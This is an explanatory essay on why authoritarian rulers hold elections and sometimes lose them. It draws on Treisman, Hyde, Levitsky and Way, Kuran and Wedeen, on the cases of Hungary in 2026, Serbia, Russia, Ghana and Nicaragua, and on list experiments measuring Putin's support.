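### Rulers who misjudged the vote

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, argues that most rulers who gave way to democracy had not meant to. He examined 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of the term, and summarised each episode from historical sources. He then rated whether the ruler had chosen democracy deliberately and whether the ruler's mistakes had contributed, on a five-point scale from "very probably yes" to "very probably no".

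Treisman defines a mistake as a choice made when another feasible option had a better expected result, judged by the real probabilities rather than the ruler's beliefs. A ruler who reasons perfectly can therefore still make a mistake if his information is wrong, but a sensible gamble that fails doesn't count as one.

Rulers' mistakes probably or very probably contributed in 67–85% of cases, depending on how democratisation is defined. Theories in which rulers choose democracy, for instance to prevent a revolution, fitted 22–39% of cases. The mistakes fall into ten types. One is calling an election and losing it, which Treisman (2017) had already named as a common mistake. Others include starting a war and losing it, ignoring unrest until it was too late, and choosing a successor who secretly wanted democracy.

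Treisman gives the example of Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler of Chile, who overestimated his popularity and lost a referendum in 1988. Knutsen and colleagues instead list Chile among the cases where the vote seems to have had no independent effect, because a negotiated transition was already under way. Treisman's account seems more convincing, since Pinochet was trying to win and his defeat divided the people around him.

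This method is vulnerable to hindsight. A historian who knows that a ruler lost will look for the warning the ruler ignored, and may not ask how many other rulers ignored similar warnings and won. Treisman does not classify every fall as a mistake, however. In Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, he writes that Ecuador's president Juan de Dios Martínez Mera, whom strikes and protests forced out during the Great Depression, could probably have done nothing to save himself.

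Treisman also studied only cases in which democracy followed. If 100 rulers called elections they expected to win and five lost, his data would include those five and omit the other 95. His figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how risky an election is for a ruler, and he does not claim that they can. Knutsen and colleagues' data can be used this way because they include the regimes that survived.

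### What an election gives the opposition

People who dislike a ruler often stay at home because they do not know whether others will join them. If the police can arrest 500 people, a protester in a crowd of 1,000 has a one in two chance of arrest, but in a crowd of 100,000 the chance is one in 200. Everyone would be safer if they all protested on the same day, and an election gives them a shared date when censorship makes it hard to agree on one.

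An election also gives opponents a reason to choose a common candidate, especially for an office that only one person can hold. The candidate can register, hold rallies and file complaints under the government's own laws. The government can ban him, but it has to do so in public, as Russia's government did with Yabloko. Finally, the law requires a count, and opponents who keep their own record of the results can show that the official one is false.

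Serbia's opposition used all of these in 2000. President Slobodan Milošević called an early election for that September, and most of his opponents united behind Vojislav Koštunica. The opposition's own figures from polling stations showed that Koštunica had won outright, but the official commission ordered a second round, and he refused to take part. On 5 October a huge crowd took over the parliament building in Belgrade, and Milošević conceded the next day.

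The political scientist Joshua Tucker, whom Knutsen and colleagues quote, argues that people protest election fraud because it wrongs the whole country at once. A bribe or a beating usually wrongs one person, who has to decide whether to act alone.

A crowd can also remove a ruler without defeating his army. Officers who see the crowd may decide that he is too unpopular to defend, or that they should replace him before a revolution removes them too. The risk of a coup rises after elections in which the opposition does well.

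### The rules Fidesz wrote

Hungary is a recent case in which the ruler lost at the polls and left without a revolt. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. In 2011 it adopted a new constitution and a new electoral law. A later government would need the same majority to amend this constitution. With fewer seats, it would have to govern alongside officials Orbán had appointed, and the Constitutional Court could block its reforms, as bluewin's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) points out.

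Hungary's electoral law gave a large bonus to whichever party came first. Of the 199 seats, 106 go to district winners and 93 to national party lists in proportion to votes. The law adds votes for defeated district candidates to their parties' list totals, but it also adds the winner's surplus votes to his party's total, which Hungarians call "winner compensation". If a candidate wins a district by 30,000 votes to 20,000, his party gets the seat and a further 9,999 list votes.

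An invented country with 16 district seats and 14 list seats, close to Hungary's ratio, shows how much each part of the electoral system matters. Party A beats party B by 60% to 40% in every district and on the lists.

| Rule | A's district seats | A's list seats | A's share of all 30 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats proportional | – | – | 60% (18 seats) |
| Districts and lists, adding losing votes only | 16 | 6 | 73% (22 seats) |
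| Districts and lists, adding surplus votes too | 16 | 7 | 77% (23 seats) |

Adding losing votes splits the list seats 8 to 6 in B's favour, because B gets credit for all its defeated candidates. Winner compensation makes the split 7 to 7, which gives A one more seat. But A would get the other four of its five extra seats without winner compensation, because they come from winning every district.

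Hungary's electoral system puts a divided opposition at a disadvantage, because a party can win a district with well under half the vote. Six opposition parties therefore ran together in 2022, but joint candidates are little help when most voters prefer the government, and Fidesz still won 54.1% of the list vote and 135 seats.

In December 2024 the Fidesz majority redrew some districts, taking two from Budapest, where the opposition was strong, and adding two in the surrounding county. The government cited population changes. By estimates made before the 2026 election, the main opposition party would need to lead nationally by three to five points to win a majority of seats.

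### The defeat of April 2026

That party was Tisza, which almost nobody had heard of before 2024. Its leader, Péter Magyar, was a Fidesz insider and the former husband of a justice minister. He broke with the government in February 2024, after a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. In June, Tisza won nearly 30% of the vote in the European Parliament election. The result gave Orbán's opponents official evidence of who could beat him.

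Other opposition parties began to withdraw. The Socialists, who had governed Hungary before Orbán, pulled out in February 2026 and called the electoral system legalised cheating. They said the only way to overcome it was to unite behind the strongest opposition candidate. Hungarians voted on 12 April, and Orbán lost after 16 years in power. Turnout was 79%.

| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Seats (of 199) | Share of seats |
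|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 | 70.9% |

The bonus went to the winner, Tisza, which got six more seats than Fidesz had previously won with a slightly larger share of the vote. If all 199 seats had been divided in proportion among the three parties that passed the 5% threshold, Tisza would have had 109, Fidesz 79 and the far-right Our Homeland 11. Voters and parties might have behaved differently under such a system, but with these votes Tisza would still have governed.

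Fidesz had protected its appointees by requiring a two-thirds majority to remove them, but its own electoral law gave Tisza that majority. Without that law, Tisza would not have had the 133 seats it needed to change the constitution. On election night, Magyar told the president, the heads of the judicial bodies and the chief prosecutor to resign or face removal, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Tisza Party Secures Two-Thirds Majority, Fidesz–KDNP to Continue in Opposition* (2026). Parliament passed a constitutional amendment to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, who was out of office by late July. Topky's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* reported that the opposition and human rights groups criticised his removal and a new twelve-year limit on how long deputies can serve.

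Tisza has also promised to change the electoral law, but it has less reason to hurry now that the law benefits it. In July its legal spokesman said the reform would make it unlikely for any party to win two-thirds of the seats. By November Magyar did not want to rule out such majorities, and the new law was still 18 months to two years away, according to Sereg's *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit* (2026). Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026) reported that Tisza wants to abolish winner compensation but has not made a final decision. If the invented country is a fair guide, this change alone would leave most of the bonus in place.

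### Why Orbán conceded

Orbán conceded on election night and telephoned Magyar to congratulate him. He told supporters, "Whatever happens, we will continue to serve our country in opposition." One possible reason he accepted the result is the size of his defeat. Fidesz trailed by 14.6 points, or about 928,000 list votes. The fraud that set off the protests in Serbia in 2000 came to about 10% of the vote, so fraud on that scale would not have closed the gap.

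Fidesz had also relied more on favourable rules than on false counts, and a ruler without an organisation for falsifying results can hardly create one on election night. Trying would also have been risky for Orbán, because the European Union was already withholding billions in aid over the rule of law. By conceding, he kept a party with 52 seats and a chance of returning to office, much as the PRI did after its defeat in 2000.

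The ruler's concession does not prove that Hungary was a democracy all along. An election can be unfair even when the votes are counted honestly, and he might not have conceded if he had lost by one point instead of 15.

### How rare such defeats are

Defeats like Orbán's and Milošević's are unusual. Sassou and United Russia both won easily in 2026. In Knutsen and colleagues' data, the regime survived about 82% of the years with an executive election and about 88% of the years with any national election. The remaining 18% and 12% include coups, revolts and planned departures, so incumbents probably lose at the polls less often than that.

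A small risk in each election can add up over several. A regime that faced an 18% risk of falling in each of five executive election years would have only a 37% chance of surviving all five. The risk is much lower for some regimes than for others, which is how Mexico's PRI could win a presidential election every six years for decades. An average that combines the PRI with an unstable military government is a poor estimate of the risk to either.

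The average may also be too low for regimes like Orbán's. The data exclude countries where the opposition had a fair chance of winning, so they may omit a government that counts votes honestly and biases the rules only moderately in its own favor.

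## Foreign audiences and field experiments with election observers

Elections can endanger a ruler at home, but they can also bring him aid, trade and recognition from abroad. In October 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista, who was losing American support and fighting Fidel Castro's rebels, tried to invite observers from the United Nations and the Organization of American States (OAS) to an election. Both refused, saying they lacked the facilities. Fifty years later, a government's refusal to invite observers looked odd. When Iran announced a disputed result in 2009, President Barack Obama said nobody could be sure what had happened at the polling stations, partly because no international observers had been there.

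*The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (Hyde, 2011) tries to explain why it became common for governments to invite foreign election observers. By 2006, foreign observers monitored more than 80% of the world's elections. No government has to admit them, and they sometimes report fraud, yet Vladimir Putin, Robert Mugabe and Slobodan Milošević all invited them.

### Why cheats invite observers

Hyde compares the problem to the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay full price for either, so the owner of a good car wants a way to prove its quality. Once Western countries began to reward democracies, a government that meant to hold an honest election also wanted a way to prove it. Inviting foreign observers was a risk that a government planning to cheat would be less willing to take. As donors came to trust this signal, they grew suspicious of governments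 that did not invite observers, so even governments that planned to cheat had to invite them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler who plans to cheat gains 100 in aid and trade if observers approve his election and loses 50 if they condemn it. If *q* is the chance that they condemn it, inviting them is worth on average

100 × (1 − *q*) − 50 × *q* = 100 − 150*q*.

While observers are still unusual, donors learn little from their absence, and he gets 40 without them, so he invites them only if the risk of condemnation is below 40%. Once donors treat a refusal as an admission of fraud, he gets nothing without observers and will accept a risk of up to 67%. This shift would explain why invitations kept increasing even though observers went on criticising elections.

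The theory applies only to governments whose intentions are in doubt. A ruler who allows no opponents gains little from observers, because everyone already knows that his election is undemocratic.

Hyde argues that donors had made clear that they wanted democracy without saying how a government should prove its commitment, and that governments themselves came up with the idea of inviting observers. Powerful countries did sometimes demand observers. In 2002, President George W. Bush told Cuba that he would consider easing sanctions only after international monitors had certified its elections. But inviting observers had already become normal by the end of the 1990s.

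### Western leverage and linkage

Some rulers care much more about Western approval than others. Levitsky and Way (2010) explain the difference by comparing 35 competitive authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2008. They call a government's vulnerability to Western pressure "leverage", which is greatest in small countries that depend on aid. "Linkage" is the density of a country's ties to the United States and the European Union through trade, migration, education, the media and campaign groups.

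Levitsky and Way consider linkage more important than leverage. A donor can threaten to cut aid, but it may overlook abuses between elections and accept a passable vote. Where ties to the West are dense, news of abuses spreads quickly, and many people in the country would lose money or opportunities if the West isolated it. Most regimes with dense ties democratised, including those of Slovakia and Mexico. Few regimes with thin ties did, and their rulers' survival depended on how well organised their parties and security forces were.

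Linkage is hard to separate from geography. Most of the closely tied countries are near the European Union or the United States, and several had the prospect of joining the Union, a much larger reward than most donors can offer. Jakob Tolstrup, in *When Can External Actors Influence Democratization?* (2013), adds that a country's ruling elites act as gatekeepers who can strengthen its foreign ties or cut them. Weak ties may therefore be a result of authoritarian rule as well as a cause of it. Rulers can also build ties with other autocracies. Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz found in *Ties to the Rest* (2017) that these ties affect how long authoritarian regimes last.

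Hungary is a difficult case for the theory. It belongs to the European Union, and few countries have denser ties to the West. Those ties did not stop Viktor Orbán from tilting the rules in his favour for 16 years, though they may have made it harder for him to reject his defeat.

### Observers at the polling station

Observers tend to visit polling stations that are easy to reach or where they expect trouble, so these stations differ from the rest even before observers arrive. To measure the effect of observers, researchers need them to visit stations chosen at random, or nearly so.

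Armenia's presidential election of 2003 came close to being a field experiment. Hyde argued that international monitors were spread across the country in a way functionally equivalent to random assignment, according to the blog Election Updates. In the first round, President Robert Kocharian's share of the vote was about 6 percentage points lower at the stations they visited, as Good Authority reports. He fell 0.52 points short of avoiding a second round, so the observers may have forced him into one. If the 6-point estimate is right, visits to stations with only about 9% of the votes would have been enough to do this.

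The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* warns that fraud may not explain the gap, because the observers' presence could have affected the vote indirectly. For example, some opposition supporters may have felt safer voting with foreigners nearby.

In *Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections*, Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues (2012) worked with the monitoring group Citizen Observer to randomly assign observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations for the December 2011 vote. They kept the list from officials, and even from the observers, until the last possible moment, according to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow*. Officials therefore had little time to prepare.

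Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that United Russia's true share in Moscow was at least 11 percentage points below the official figure, or about 36% instead of 47%. The gap could be larger because observers may not have stopped all the fraud where they were present. According to FREE Policy Briefs, the party's results in precincts with substantial fraud centred on about 55%, and turnout showed a similar pattern. Ballot stuffing would produce such a pattern. Losing about five points nationally would have cost United Russia its narrow majority in the Duma, but the experiment covered only Moscow, so it cannot show that fraud produced the majority.

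A larger experiment at the same election found much smaller effects. *Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) reports that 768 observers, randomly assigned to polling stations in 21 Russian cities, had only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote.

There may have been less fraud in those cities than in Moscow. Officials may also have cheated in ways that observers could not prevent, such as changing the totals after the observers left the polling station. These experiments measure only the fraud that observers deter, so a small effect does not show that an election was clean.

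Comparing observed and unobserved stations can also overstate how much observers reduce fraud. If party workers move the fraud to nearby unobserved stations, those stations will have more fraud than they would have had without any observers. Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, designed an experiment in Ghana to detect this displacement.

They studied voter registration before the 2008 election. The Electoral Commission had expected 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million. Some people had registered again by mistake after losing their cards, but the parties also ferried supporters to registration centres. A party that plans to stuff ballot boxes needs extra names on the register, because otherwise turnout will look suspiciously high.

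Ichino and Schündeln grouped constituencies by the results of the previous parliamentary election. They then randomly assigned observers to 13 constituencies and none to 26 similar ones. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas for observers to visit. This let them compare unobserved areas near an observer with areas in constituencies that had no observers.

Registration grew by about 26% on average between 2004 and 2008. In constituencies with observers, it grew about 3.5 percentage points less in observed areas than in unobserved ones. But each observed area within 5 km raised an unobserved area's growth by 2.7 points. The estimates combine as follows, leaving aside observers more than 5 km away.

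| Observed areas within 5 km of an unobserved area | Growth in registration compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 points lower |
| One | 1.4 points lower |
| Two | 1.3 points higher |

Observers thus seem to have discouraged false registration across a whole constituency while pushing some of it into neighbouring areas. The 4.1-point effect is the least certain of these estimates because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. When Ichino and Schündeln left neighbouring areas out of the calculation, they detected no effect of observers.

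The increase in registration in neighbouring areas is good evidence that party workers were responding to the observers. If observers had only made registration officials slower or more careful, registration there should have fallen or stayed the same.

Another experiment examined polling day in Ghana's 2012 election. According to EGAP's *Brief 11*, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 of the 4,000 observers fielded by a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups. An early analysis found that unobserved polling places near observed ones were 75% more likely to have fraud than those with no observers nearby. The increase occurred mostly in the two main parties' strongholds, where they had the organisation to shift fraud to unobserved polling places.

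The results from Ghana may not apply to foreign observers under an authoritarian government, because Ghana is a democracy in which either main party can win and the observers were Ghanaian. But a ruler whose own officials run every polling station could probably move fraud away from observers at least as easily as Ghana's parties did.

### Manipulation that observers miss

Rulers can also interfere before the observers arrive. Simpser and Daniela Donno argued in *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012) that good monitoring may encourage this, because a government that can no longer safely stuff ballot boxes may turn to controlling the courts, the civil service and the media. This puts its rivals at a disadvantage long before the vote, and the damage lasts after it.

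Using data on 144 countries from 1990 to 2007, Simpser and Donno found that high-quality monitoring made the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom worse on average. The result held when they used statistical methods designed to rule out the possibility that countries with deteriorating institutions attract more observers. These methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check, so this evidence is weaker than that from the randomized experiments in Moscow and Ghana.

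Election observers reduced Kocharian's vote in Armenia, but they may also have led his government to start cheating earlier in the electoral process after 2003, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*. Russia's authorities likewise put more effort into excluding candidates after the protests of 2011, though there Russian voters with cameras had exposed the fraud.

A ruler who still wants foreign observers can invite friendlier ones. In a 2013 article in Foreign Policy, Christopher Walker and Alexander Cooley popularised the name "zombie" monitors for groups that look like independent observers but exist to approve bad elections. In the numerical example, inviting only such groups brings *q*, the risk of condemnation, close to zero.

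But informed donors will soon stop rewarding rulers for approval that any ruler can get. Friendly observers may be more useful with other audiences. State television can show foreigners praising the vote, and another government that would rather ignore the fraud can quote them. Russia chose its own foreign guests for the Duma election of September 2026 and left out the OSCE, which had often criticised its elections.

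### When foreign pressure weakens

In July 2025 the US State Department reportedly told American diplomats to stop commenting on the fairness of foreign elections unless a clear American interest was at stake. If other donors also lose interest, foreign approval will be worth less to rulers. Suppose the value of approval in the example falls from 100 to 10, while the loss from condemnation stays at 50. The ruler will then invite observers only if the risk of condemnation is below about 17%. Hyde's theory predicts that rulers who cheat will first stop inviting critical observers. They have reason to stop holding elections only if foreign approval was their main reason for holding them.

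Russia has acted as the theory predicts, but the State Department did not cause this. The OSCE had already been unable to observe Russia's national elections in 2021 and 2024.

Nicaragua seemed to be going further. Daniel Ortega, president since 2007, had dismantled the conditions for real competition before the 2016 election and jailed opposition leaders before the 2021 election (Méndez Dardón 2026, *Nicaragua*). On 19 July 2026 he declared that the country would "never, never, never" hold elections again, according to CSIS's *Nicaragua's Dictatorship Deepens*.

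Wiebrecht (2026), in *Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua plans to scrap elections*, first published by The Conversation, took Ortega's speech literally. He saw the announcement as a sign that autocrats care less about international legitimacy and that many of them no longer need even the appearance of democracy. But the day after the speech, Breda (2026), in *Has Ortega closed the door on political change in Nicaragua?*, thought Ortega meant to end only the elections that opponents might win.

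Breda's reading has been more accurate so far. On 1 September the National Assembly gave first approval to a reform that keeps elections but bars "traitors" from standing. It also extends terms of office from six years to seven, which moves the next election from November 2027 to November 2028, according to 14ymedio's *Nicaragua reforma su Constitución para blindar el poder de Ortega y Murillo* (2026). The Assembly has to approve the reform again, in a vote Ortega has set for 18 January 2027.

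Later in September the Assembly's president, Gustavo Porras, told the 14 legal parties to prepare for 2028 and insisted that there would be elections. Thirteen of them are a formal opposition that in practice works with the government, according to Infobae's *Gustavo Porras, el hombre sancionado por cuatro potencias que ahora convoca elecciones* (2026). Nicaragua thus still plans to hold a façade election, though Ortega had appeared to give up on holding one.

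Foreign pressure may have contributed to this. In late July the United States and the European Union criticised the plan, and the government postponed the vote on it from August to September, as Periodista Digital's *El régimen de Ortega congela la reforma que borraba a la oposición* (2026) reported. The government also presented the reform to foreign diplomats, which suggests that it cared at least somewhat about foreign opinion. However, the delay did not produce a milder reform, and if Breda was right, Ortega had never intended to abolish every election.

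Nicaragua is also a poor test of what happens when foreign pressure falls, because the pressure on it rose. The United States imposed sanctions on Ortega, his relatives and much of his government. In August, 26 members of the OAS voted to call a meeting of foreign ministers, with Brazil against and Mexico abstaining, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *OEA reunirá a cancilleres para actuar ante suspensión de elecciones en Nicaragua* (2026). The United States evidently still comments on elections when it dislikes the government holding them. If rulers conclude that criticism depends on their relations with the United States rather than on how they run elections, they have less reason to run them better.

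The OAS meeting on 2 October showed how limited collective pressure can be. OAS members unanimously called for free elections with credible international observation, but only seven of the 34 sent their foreign ministers and the resolution contained no specific sanctions, according to ABC Color's *EEUU deja "todas las opciones sobre la mesa" tras la resolución* (2026). The OAS cannot impose collective sanctions on Nicaragua, which left in 2023. The organisation set up a group to seek talks and gave it 60 days to report, according to Teleamazonas' *La OEA acuerda crear un grupo de negociación con Nicaragua* (2026).

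Levitsky and Way's theory implies that outside pressure should have had more effect on Nicaragua, which is small and poor, belongs to a free trade agreement with the United States and has a large diaspora there. But Ortega has found other partners. CSIS reports that Nicaragua has signed infrastructure agreements worth nearly $1.5 billion with China since 2021, and that the government uses Russian equipment to watch its opponents. Many of the Nicaraguans with the strongest foreign ties are now in exile, where they can lobby foreign governments but have trouble organising people back in Nicaragua.

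Ortega also had domestic reasons for changing the electoral calendar. His wife and co-president, Rosario Murillo, is less popular within the government than he is, and CSIS argues that longer terms make it less likely that she will have to face an election alone. This explains the delay better than it explains why there will be an election at all. Perhaps the seats are still useful as rewards for loyal politicians. Ortega will learn much less about discontent from this vote than from earlier ones, which showed him roughly where his opponents lived even though they were tightly controlled.

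Wiebrecht counts only a handful of countries whose rulers do without elections, among them Saudi Arabia, Brunei and Eritrea. Myanmar's military rulers held a general election in 2025–26 while fighting a civil war and controlling only part of the country, which suggests that they expected to gain something from it. Wiebrecht thinks they wanted legitimacy both at home and abroad, so the case does not separate the two motives.

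Mexico separates them better, because the PRI and its predecessors had held regular elections for decades before foreign observers became common. Foreign rewards may explain why many rulers adopted multiparty elections after the Cold War, but they cannot explain the PRI's elections. They also do not easily explain Russia's, since its government had little Western approval left to lose by September 2026 but still spent weeks getting people to the polls.

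## Fieldwork and opinion surveys on obedience without belief

The managers who got Russian state employees to the polls in September 2026 checked whether their staff had voted, but did not need to know what they thought of the government. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen described a much more extravagant case of this indifference to belief in Syria under Hafez al-Assad, president from 1971 to 2000. Official praise called Assad the country's "premier pharmacist" and suggested that he was immortal. In *Ambiguities of Domination*, a book based on fieldwork in Syria, Wedeen (2015) asks why a poor government spent so much on claims so hard to believe.

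Her answer, as quoted in a Middle East Quarterly review, is that the cult showed that "his regime can compel people to say the ridiculous and to avow the absurd". A citizen who praises the president's skill as a pharmacist, when everyone listening knows he is pretending, proves the president's power over him in a way that sincere praise would not. The government needed Syrians only to act "as if" they revered Assad.

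Wedeen begins her article *Acting “As If”* (2004) with a story she heard in Syria a few days after it supposedly happened. A visiting officer ordered a regiment's soldiers to describe their dreams from the night before. One said he had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. Another said he had seen the leader crush the sun in his hands and then light up the world with his own face. More soldiers then described their dreams.

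Each soldier had taken part in the performance and watched his comrades do the same, though the officer learned nothing about anyone's dreams. Wedeen argues that the cult made Syrians complicit in this way and isolated them from one another. A soldier who wanted to refuse an order would have to wonder which of his comrades would stand with him.

Syrians understood what Assad's cult was for, and many of them made fun of it, sometimes using its own symbols. Wedeen's fieldwork is good evidence that people pretended and knew that others were pretending. It is weaker evidence that the pretending kept them obedient, because they might have obeyed just as well without the cult, out of fear of Assad's large secret police and his army, which had killed thousands of people in the city of Hama in 1982.

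### The greengrocer's sign

In *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech playwright Václav Havel (1978) had described something similar in communist Czechoslovakia. He imagines a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the World, Unite!" in his shop window. Head office sent it with the onions and carrots, and he displays it because everyone does and because he could get into trouble if he didn't. His customers hardly notice it. A woman who walks past without reading it may have hung a similar slogan in her own office an hour before. But together, thousands of such signs remind everyone what the authorities expect, so the greengrocer and the woman each help keep the other in line.

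Havel and Wedeen disagree about why the words matter. Havel thinks the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient". The slogan about workers is respectable, so it lets him obey without admitting, even to himself, that he is afraid. Wedeen thinks praise of Assad the pharmacist worked because it was absurd. An absurd demand is a better test of obedience, but it also humiliates people and gives them another reason to hate the ruler who makes it.

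Havel then imagines that the greengrocer stops putting up the signs. He loses his position as manager, his pay falls, and his children may not get into university. Havel argues that such a small act is punished so heavily because it shows everyone else that it is possible to refuse.

### Ten people and one protest

The effect of a single refusal depends on how many others are almost ready to follow. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models this using preference falsification, the public expression of a political view that differs from the one held in private. People in the model know their own choice will not decide who governs. They weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of lying about what they think.

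Let *x* be how far someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* the share of the country he expects to support it in public. He sides with the opposition when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* and *f* are the rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, and each grows with the number of people on that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when a person's public position matches his private one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward for joining a side is 4 times that side's share of the public, and that the satisfaction of complete honesty is 2. Then even someone who privately rejects the government entirely will support it in public until he expects a quarter of the country to oppose it openly.

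Each person therefore has a threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already used this word for the share of a group that someone must see join a riot before joining. The table shows three invented towns of ten people, with each person's threshold given as the number of people who must already be protesting before he or she joins.

| Town | The ten thresholds | Average | People who protest |
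|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

In town A one person protests alone, because nobody else will join until at least two people are protesting. Town B is identical except that one resident needs to see only one protester, perhaps because the police have just arrested his cousin. He joins the first protester, a third person then joins them, and soon the whole town is protesting. In town C everybody is much readier to protest than the average person in A or B, but nobody will go first. Macy and Evtushenko make the same point about larger groups. If 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, meaning the number of others who must take part before they will, all of them end up taking part, while a willing group with no instigator does nothing.

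A visitor would see one protester in town A and none in town C, and would probably conclude that C was more contented. This is why, on Kuran's account, revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The Shah's opponents didn't foresee his fall either. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. In December his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out.

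The evidence that Iran's revolution surprised people is stronger than the evidence that hidden opinions explain the surprise, since many Iranians may really have changed their minds during 1978. Snyder and Tilly's research gives Kuran some support. They found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960, as one would expect if protest depends on thresholds as well as on discontent. But nobody can list a country's thresholds in advance, and after a revolution it is easy to invent a list that fits.

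Kuran's model also helps explain what insincere praise could still hide in Wedeen's account, if Syrians could all see that it was insincere and so already knew that many others disliked the government. In the model, people respond to how many others they expect to oppose the government in public. If you have just watched your neighbour salute the president's portrait, you have little reason to expect him to do that, even if you know he despises the president.

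### How a list experiment works

Wedeen and Havel described pretence but could not measure how common it was. Pollsters who ask people directly face the problem that respondents may be pretending to them too. In early 2015 the Levada Center, a respected Russian polling organisation, found that 86–88% of Russians said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used a list experiment to find out how many of them meant it.

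In one version, the interviewer shows a random half of respondents the names of three party leaders, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. The other half see the same names plus Putin's. Respondents say how many of these politicians they support but not which ones, so an answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether someone supports Putin.

In January 2015 people with the short list supported 1.11 politicians on average, and people with the long list supported 1.92. Since chance alone decided who got which list, the two groups should have liked the first three men about equally. The difference must come from Putin:

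1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81% support.

The first list, which named party leaders alongside Putin, put his support at 81%. That is five points below the 86% who said yes to the direct question, and the difference is not statistically significant. A second list, which replaced the party leaders with Stalin, Leonid Brezhnev and Boris Yeltsin, gave 79%. The researchers concluded that most of Putin's support was sincere.

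A list does not protect everyone, however. A respondent who supports nobody on it has to answer "zero", which reveals that he does not support Putin, so he may say "one" to be safe. In an earlier memo with the same title, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015) calculated how much this could inflate the estimate of Putin's support. With Putin on the list, 33–37% of respondents said they supported exactly one politician. If all of them were frightened opponents who really supported nobody on the list, Putin's support would fall to about 45%. This is a very harsh assumption, because it means that nobody in the country supported only Putin among the politicians listed.

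### When the lists stopped agreeing with the polls

The team repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, and this time the lists put Putin's support far below the direct answers. The gap seemed to show that Russians had become more afraid, perhaps because of the poisoning and arrest of Alexei Navalny. But Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, had also run lists about people whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro and Brezhnev, who died in 1982. The table's figure for Putin comes from the list of past leaders.

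| Person and date | Direct question | List | List minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2015 | 88% | 79% | −9 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 48% | −21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | −21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | −14 |

The likelier explanation for the 21-point gap in 2021 is artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount as a list gets longer, whatever is on it. The lists about Castro and Brezhnev make it harder to conclude that a fifth of the country was lying about Putin. For that to be true, Russians would have had to be just as nervous about Brezhnev, yet feel free to say they supported Navalny, whom the state had just jailed. Frye and colleagues tentatively conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

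Why people undercount is still unclear. Careless answers could be part of the reason, because random errors would pull every estimate towards 50%, lowering Putin's and Castro's figures and raising Navalny's. But carelessness cannot be the full explanation, because it would also have raised the figure for the businessman Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist presidential candidate, whose support was 30% in the direct question and only 18% in the list. The list estimates are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, compared with about two for the direct question. In June 2022 Putin's gap was seven points wider than Castro's, and the experiment cannot show whether that difference was due to fear or chance.

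Using the lists to track changes is safer. Putin's support rose by 15 points on both measures between June 2021 and June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The rise was real unless people also began to undercount differently.

Frye and colleagues note that list experiments by Kirill Kalinin and Henry Hale, which asked about voting for Putin instead of supporting him, generally suggested more pretence than this. Approval has stayed high when people are asked directly, and the Levada Center recorded 85–87% in 2024, according to iStories (2024). An experiment from 2022 cannot show how much of that approval was sincere, because open criticism had become more dangerous by 2024.

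### How pretence and sincere support can coexist

Wedeen's fieldwork suggests that nearly everyone was pretending, whereas the Russian experiments suggest that most people were sincere. Differences between the two countries explain part of this gap. Praising Putin's activities to a pollster demands less than reporting a dream about ladders of fire, and Russians could cite years of rising incomes as a reason for their praise.

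The two methods also measure different things. Wedeen watched what people did when the state told them to perform, while the pollsters asked people what they thought of Putin. A teacher in Yakutsk might sincerely approve of Putin and still resent having to report which parents had voted. A list experiment would count her as a supporter, an ethnographer would find her complying without conviction, and both findings would be accurate.

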